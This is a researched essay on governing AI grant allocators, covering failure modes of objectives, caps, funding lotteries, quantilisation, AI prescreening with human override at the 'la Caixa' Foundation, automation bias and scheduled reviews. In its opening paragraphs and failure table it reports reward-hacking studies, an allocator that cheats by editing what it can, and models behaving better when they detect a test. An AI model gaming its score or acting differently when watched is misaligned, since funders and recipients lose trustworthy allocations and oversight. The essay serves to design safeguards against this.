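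*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that models were sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game. The funder should therefore use many wordings and set the pass mark before seeing any results. Held-out measures also have limits. In programming tasks, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added very little to what an AI judge could detect. Hidden programming tests usually resemble the visible ones, so a funder will probably learn more from a different kind of measure, such as child deaths alongside doses delivered.

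Even a thorough test covers only the flaws that somebody thought to plant, and a model may behave better if it detects that the proposals are invented. Passing would justify a trial with a small share of the budget. Failing would be more conclusive, because there is no reason to expect an allocator that funds bad grants in a simulation to do better with real ones.

The table below lists the main ways an objective can fail, what has limited each failure when people make the allocations, and whether that limit would still apply to an AI allocator.

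| Failure | Restraint among people | With an AI allocator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted values lose resources | Budgets change slowly and staff defend neglected work | Weaker, since software can reach the extreme in one step | Theorem; no test on grants |
| The top-ranked option disappoints | Short lists | Weaker with wide searches, though shrinking the estimates helps | Strong mathematics; few funder lookbacks |
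| The score rises while quality falls | Little time to search | Absent unless designers limit the search | Strong experiments on chatbots; none on grants |
| Recipients game the measure | Professional pride, audits and ignorance of the formula | Partly survives, but applicants can rehearse on a public model | Strong field record for people; early for AI reviewers |
| Reports are biased | Site visits and local knowledge | Lost if the system reads only documents | Strong field record; the transfer to AI is an inference |
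| The allocator cheats | Conscience, colleagues and the law | Varies widely by model and by what it can edit | Strong experiments; field data only from coding |
| Funders share the same errors | Different staff with different views | Weaker if many use the same model | Mostly arithmetic; indirect experiments |
| A bad rule goes uncorrected | Staff discretion | Absent in code, unpredictable in language models | Individual cases |
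| The objective is itself unlawful | Objections from officials, then the courts | Courts remain; fewer officials may see the decision | One well-documented case |

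## Limiting, overriding and revising the objective

Testing will miss some flaws in an objective, so funders also need ways to limit the harm those flaws can do. Most of these methods are much older than AI.

### Caps and separate budgets

An allocator that maximises its score per dollar will keep giving money to the top-scoring option until that option can't use any more. An error in that one score can then waste the whole budget. A cap on what any one recipient can get forces the allocator to fund options further down the list as well.

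In the test with planted bad grants, the 39 proposals that scored at least 4 had an average true value of 0.50, while the 860 that scored at least 2 averaged 1.00. If benefits grow in proportion to grant size, a cap that spread the same budget over the larger group would double the benefit. But without the planted proposals, the smaller group would have averaged 2.2 and the larger one 1.3, so the cap would have reduced the benefit by about 40%. A cap therefore helps most when a funder has good reason to distrust its highest scores.

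Caps are also unpopular with the recipients they affect. In May 2017 the NIH proposed limiting each researcher to roughly the equivalent of three standard grants, because extra grants to the same laboratory seemed to bring diminishing returns. It dropped the plan about a month later, after researchers objected that it would penalise productive laboratories. An AI allocator's cap should be set in ordinary code that the allocator cannot edit. The cap should also count related applicants together, since a charity could otherwise avoid it by applying under several names.

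A funder that is unsure of its values can divide its budget between moral outlooks. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did this, and Holden Karnofsky explained why in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities if a year of a hen's life mattered as much as a year of a person's. The campaigns were still about 100 times better if a person's year mattered a hundred times more, but they did no good if hens' suffering did not matter at all.

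Under a single objective, all the money would almost certainly go to one side, and which side would depend on a number nobody knows. Karnofsky proposed putting substantial money behind each outlook he found highly plausible, partly because the first few million dollars spent on a cause tend to do more good than later ones.

Separate budgets can bring back the problem of the funder that bought nets in one month and expensive schooling in another. Each budget uses its own weights, so the two together may achieve less of both aims than a single plan could. Someone also has to set each budget's share, and they cannot use results to check whether the shares are right, because the outlooks disagree about what a good result is.

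An AI allocator could use a separate objective for each budget, so that a mistake in one objective could not take money from the other budgets. But if the same model reads the applications for every budget, its misreadings will still affect them all.

### Lotteries among close proposals

Funders often choose between proposals that reviewers can barely tell apart. British reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only 0.24. By a rough calculation, if one reviewer's scores for two proposals differ by half a standard deviation, the higher-scoring one is better only about 58% of the time. Choosing between such proposals by lottery sacrifices little quality and prevents a small bias in the scores from deciding every close case.

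The British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research in the UK, uses a lottery for its Small Research Grants. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and a random draw then determines which of those that pass are funded. By January 2025, award holders worked at 112 institutions, and more than 40 were independent researchers. The Academy wanted to reduce its assessors' workload, but after the change the scheme attracted about 500 more applicants a year, which probably used up some of the time saved. The number of Asian and British Asian applicants rose disproportionately.

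Austria's national science fund has used a lottery for high-risk research since 2019. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, the fund's board screens anonymised applications, an international jury chooses the fundable ones, and a draw decides which of those get funded. The fund also tells applicants in advance that it accepts failure.

A German foundation that supports university teaching tried holding a lottery before peer review, so that reviewers had fewer applications to read. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. The researchers compared data from before and after the change, so other factors may have contributed.

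Lotteries also give funders a comparison group, which they lose when they strictly rank applicants. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 winners and losers for an average of 3.8 years and found that winning had no clear effect on publications or citations. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

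*Assessment lotteries*, a guide from CoARA, an international coalition for reforming research assessment, says that the effects of such lotteries remain largely unknown. Trials of them do not establish whether a lottery leads to better or worse research.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which interviews the leading applicants to its large biomedical programme, considered a lottery but decided against it. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the foundation feared funding weak projects, since about 30% of the proposals that reached peer review were still immature. The foundation also rejected a lottery after peer review because interviews change the ranking so much. In 2020, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interview panels.

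Carbonell Cortés and colleagues take this as evidence that interviews matter, but shuffling twelve proposals at random would move them almost as far, 3.97 places on average. The written scores were apparently a poor predictor of how finalists would do at interview. The interviews may have revealed something important, or may have been just as noisy. Having two panels interview the same finalists separately would help show which.

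### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed a similar rule for AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem through the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market. If crashing the market would raise its profits, its objective includes nothing against doing so.

Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as the grants careful human staff would make. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, and draws one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to how likely the staff were to choose it.

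The options that remain had a total probability of $q$ under $\gamma$. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each by $1/q$. If $Q(a)$ is its probability of choosing option $a$, then $Q(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ for every option. For any harm $h(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[h].$$

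The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what the trusted staff would cause. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or how to measure it, so the rule is useful against undiscovered flaws.

Suppose one in a thousand of the staff's grants does serious harm. The table shows the average true value of the ordinary grants chosen, using the earlier example in which true values and errors have the same bell-shaped distribution.

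| Fraction kept ($q$) | Average true value | Highest possible chance of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (copy the staff) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 100% |

Keeping the top 10% of grants by score gives half the gain of keeping the top 0.1%, and it meaningfully limits the risk. Keeping only the top 0.1% provides no such limit, because a flaw in the score could make every grant in that fraction a harmful one.

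A lottery among the best-scoring tenth of applicants is a quantilizer whose trusted distribution is the applicant pool. In the planted-grant test, bad grants made up 1% of the pool, so they could make up at most 12% of the top-scoring 8.6%, even if all of them scored that high. They actually made up 10%.

But a funder has less reason to trust an applicant pool than its own past choices. If companies start generating hundreds of polished, useless proposals, the share of bad applications rises, and so does the limit. Using past grants as the trusted distribution avoids this, but it makes the allocator unlikely to fund anything the funder's staff would rarely have considered.

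The guarantee also weakens when harm comes from a combination of grants. Three health projects might each be harmless but together hire away most of a district's nurses. If a quantilizer draws each grant separately, the limit on that combined harm is $1/q^3$ times the trusted level, or 1,000 times when $q$ is 10%. The allocator can restore the original limit by drawing whole portfolios instead of single grants, but then it needs a trusted source of portfolios.

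### Criteria that applicants cannot predict

The defences against gaming that Manheim lists, such as secret or random criteria, each work only under certain conditions.

People tend to work out a secret measure as they see who gets rewarded, so secrecy suits a measure that the funder uses once and then replaces, as schools do with exam papers. Random weights stay hidden longer because even the funder does not know them in advance. Using several measures helps only if people cannot game them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does not protect against cheating.

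A funder that chooses the criteria after the work is finished can pick those that favour its friends. Manheim suggests having an outsider make the later choice, and limiting it to setting the weights or dropping items from a list fixed in advance.

The main objection to secret criteria is that they are unfair, because applicants cannot challenge criteria they never saw. Manheim accepts that random and late-chosen criteria can also seem unfair, and holds public authorities to a higher standard than private firms. The cancelled humanities grants are a good reason for that standard, since their recipients could not have known how a chatbot would apply the term "DEI".

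A funder can answer much of the objection by publishing every possible criterion and choosing only the weights at random. AI makes this easier because it can rescore proposals with little effort. After the deadline, the allocator could rank the proposals under a thousand random sets of weights from a published range and favour those that do well under most of them. An applicant would gain little by polishing one part of a proposal, and anyone could repeat the calculation.

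Manheim also suggests using a measure as a standard to reach instead of a quantity to maximise. B Lab's minimum requirements work this way. Once an applicant meets the standard, it has no further reason to game the measure, but it may also stop improving. A limit can also become a target. When rules capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim notes that some crews may now work more than before.

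### Human override at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation screens proposals with three language models trained on the full texts of past applications and their reviewers' scores. If all three put a proposal in the lowest class, two experienced reviewers read it quickly. The proposal goes on to full peer review if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it. The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a *Nature* news story.

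| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Reinstated | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial with no effect on funding) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2025 the reviewers reinstated 38% of the flagged proposals, so they did not approve all of the models' recommendations. If the models had decided alone, another 46 applicants would have lost their chance of a full review.

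But the reviewers reinstated a proposal whenever either of them was in doubt, so the models weren't necessarily wrong 38% of the time. None of the 30 proposals reinstated in the trial had reached the interviews in the real competition. One of the 35 reinstated in 2023 reached the interviews but did not win a grant.

The rate also covers only one kind of disagreement, because the other 592 proposals in 2025 went straight to peer review and nobody knows how many of them the same two reviewers would have rejected. The trial gives a little evidence on this. Reviewers also looked at 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and they would have discarded one that won funding.

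They also confirmed the rejection of a flagged proposal that won funding. Both projects were very different from what the programme usually supports. Models trained on past scores are likely to mark down unusual work, and a reviewer who reads quickly may do the same, so the human check is weakest on unusual proposals, where the models most need correcting.

The foundation has no results for the 76 proposals it rejected before peer review in 2025. Of the 638 that went to peer review, 34 won grants. At that rate, about four of the 76 would have won. The true number is probably lower, since the flags carry some information.

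The foundation could find out by sending twenty randomly chosen flagged proposals to full review each year, whatever the screeners thought. If none of the 100 proposals sent over five years won a grant, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of flagged proposals were wrongly flagged. Stafford (2026) describes a similar experiment, led by British research funders, in which funders' staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed but every proposal still gets its normal review.

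In 2024 rejected applicants had no way to appeal, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered a major concern. In *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (2025), Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz list plans to explain the algorithm's decisions and open the algorithm to the public. These changes would help honest applicants understand a rejection, but they would also let anyone revise a weak proposal until the models passed it. The foundation can tolerate some of this because peer reviewers still read every proposal that passes.

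### Deferring to the machine

The foundation's reviewers worried that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal would prejudice them. Agreeing with the algorithm is also easier, because a reviewer who disagrees may have to explain why. The foundation replied that hiding the algorithm's rejections would force reviewers to read every proposal in full. Instead, it reminds them that reinstating a weak proposal does much less harm than rejecting a good one.

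Evidence from radiology supports the reviewers' concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

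Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have agreed with nearly all the classifications, or they may have been too busy or too cautious to object. An override rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from deference, in Poland or in Barcelona. Funders also need to include some cases with known answers, without telling reviewers which they are, and check whether reviewers catch the mistakes.

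Nowak proposes a stricter rule for aid. The system may build a queue for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own", so a person makes every refusal and a family can ask someone for a reason. European law also requires human oversight of AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance, though Nowak does not regard oversight as a guarantee.

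The rule protects families only if someone reaches their place in the queue. Suppose 10,000 families apply, there is money for 2,000, and staff work down the list until the money runs out. They may never open the files of the last 7,000. In practice, the system has then rejected those families without a staff member deciding anything about them. A funder can reduce this risk by having staff review a random sample from the bottom of the queue before spending the last of the budget.

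### Discretion in place of a number

Sometimes the best alternative to a flawed measure is to let someone close to the work decide. In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig compared more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. Projects tended to do worse in fragile, unpredictable countries, but the decline was smaller for agencies that gave field staff more freedom. Discretion was most useful for work that head office could not easily verify, such as advising a ministry. Tight control can work well for projects that are easy to inspect, such as roads.

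The success ratings mostly came from the agencies' own evaluations, and agencies may give more freedom to staff who are already capable. Manheim cites work by Imran Rasul and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about civil servants in Nigeria. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those with more monitoring and incentives completed fewer.

A donor can also leave the decisions to the charities. MacKenzie Scott has given American non-profits billions of dollars without restricting how they use the money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied her gifts for three years, mainly by surveying and interviewing recipients. Most said the money had strengthened their finances and work. Few reported the trouble other funders had feared, which was that charities would expand too fast and collapse when the money ran out.

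These findings are encouraging, but charities have good reason to praise a donor who might give again. The study also could not show what similar charities would have achieved without a gift, and strengthening an organisation does not by itself improve anyone's life.

Discretion is also hard to audit. If a foundation officer chooses a friend's charity, there may be no stated criterion to test the decision against. Horvath's point that numbers restrain favouritism matters here, more for a ministry than for a donor spending her own fortune. A funder can keep some of that restraint by asking staff to write down what they expect from each discretionary grant and having someone else check a random sample later.

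The field staff Honig studied knew local conditions that never appeared in a report. A language model told to use its judgement would have only the report and would apply weights that nobody had chosen, so it would not reproduce what he found. An AI allocator could instead reserve a share of the budget, perhaps 10%, for local staff or recipients to spend as they think best. If independent measurement showed that their grants did better than the allocator's, the funder could increase the share.

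### Scheduled reviews

GiveWell published its first lookbacks, or reviews of completed grants, in 2025 and has since made them a routine part of its research. It reviews only some grants. If staff pick the ones that interest them, the results may not represent the rest, so at least some should be chosen at random.

One recent lookback covered Fortify Health, which helps Indian flour mills add iron and vitamins to their flour. When GiveWell made a grant in 2021, it was unsure whether the programme would grow enough to meet its funding bar. Production then rose thirtyfold at a lower cost than planned, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million. GiveWell had already made two small grants to the programme in 2018 and 2019. Similar grants to other programmes just below the bar could reveal which ones it has underestimated, which lookbacks usually miss.

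Manheim recommends setting a date for reviewing every measure and naming the events that would trigger an earlier review. Funders should do this before results arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to defend a number. A funder might suspend a measure if:

- independent surveys confirm less than 80% of a reported gain (they confirmed 53% of the extra vaccinations that governments reported to Gavi)
- the score rises for two years while a held-out measure falls
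- the measure tracks independently measured outcomes less closely after payments begin
- reviewers start to overturn many more of the system's recommendations than they used to.

The exact thresholds matter less than who applies them. Someone whose own performance depends on the measure should not decide whether to retire it.

Reviews work only if the allocator moves slowly enough for people to see what is happening. Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example limits its AI system to moving $10 million a year towards the listed goals. The true benefit peaks at 20.0 and falls to 19.9 the next year, a change that no survey would detect. If reviewers can notice only falls of 5% or more, they will stop the system three years after the peak, when the benefit is 19.0, still above the initial 17.9.

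In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth calls this approach "chill optimization", which means pursuing a measure until things start to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. It requires much less knowledge than writing down a perfect objective, but somebody still has to notice the decline. Neth warns that harm may appear late or have another cause. In the ministry's case, an epidemic could make a good policy look bad, or a growing economy could hide the damage from a bad one.

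### When the metric replaces the aim

A review also needs people who remember what the measure was for. Nguyen (2024) argues in *Value Capture* that metrics can change what people want. Value capture happens when someone with rich or still-forming values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over" their decisions (quoted in Daily Nous, *Value Capture in Philosophy*, 2026).

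Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. Before it existed, students had to ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because schools pursued different missions. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among students after the ranking appeared, and found that most of these students simply wanted the highest-ranked school. Many schools also abandoned missions that the ranking did not reward, such as serving poor local communities. The schools could have been responding to a loss of donations and applicants, but Nguyen thinks many students had adopted the ranking as their own goal.

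A measure can have this effect without any reward attached. When the United Nations began ranking countries by human development, its report explained at length how much the score left out. Governments largely ignored the explanation and became preoccupied with their rank.

Nguyen accepts some uses of proxies. Someone who counts steps to get fit, then checks after a few months whether they feel better, is still in control of the number. *The Value of Value Capture* offers some grounds for optimism about turning goals into games, such as personal fitness and a fairer division of housework. Nguyen accepts that shared numbers are worth their drawbacks for some problems, such as cutting carbon emissions, and suggests using different values at different scales. A funder could, for example, compare countries on deaths averted while letting each community decide what else its clinic should provide.

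Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that simplifying a value is enough to explain it. A simple measure can lead to better decisions than an aim too complicated to use, so Neth asks when pursuing a simple measure does harm. Neth's answer builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which fully optimising an objective drives everything it omits to the minimum. Neth finds one of their conditions implausible because it would require that things can get worse without limit.

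Neth replaces it with a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that at least one omitted good is currently above its minimum and that losing it would leave the world worse off than it is now, whatever improves in exchange. The ministry meets this condition because, if it stopped all spending on mental health, the most it could achieve with the other three goals would be 17.3, less than the 17.9 it started with. Maximising its two listed goals must therefore eventually do more harm than leaving the budget alone.

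Neth describes the result as a "vindication" of the idea that value capture is bad, but the result attributes the harm to how hard people pursue the measure. If so, a funder can safely use a crude number if it stops pursuing that number early enough. Nguyen's argument implies that this safeguard may not be enough, because people who have adopted the number as their goal have also given up thinking about what they value, and so would see no reason to stop.

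In the ministry example, the reviewers can stop the system at 19.0 only if they still care about mental health and home visits, which the score omits. If they have come to judge the budget by vaccinations and safe births alone, they will see the score improve every year and let the system continue until the omitted goals get no funding. The ministry could guard against this by letting people who use the omitted services suspend the system, since they would notice the cuts without looking at the score.
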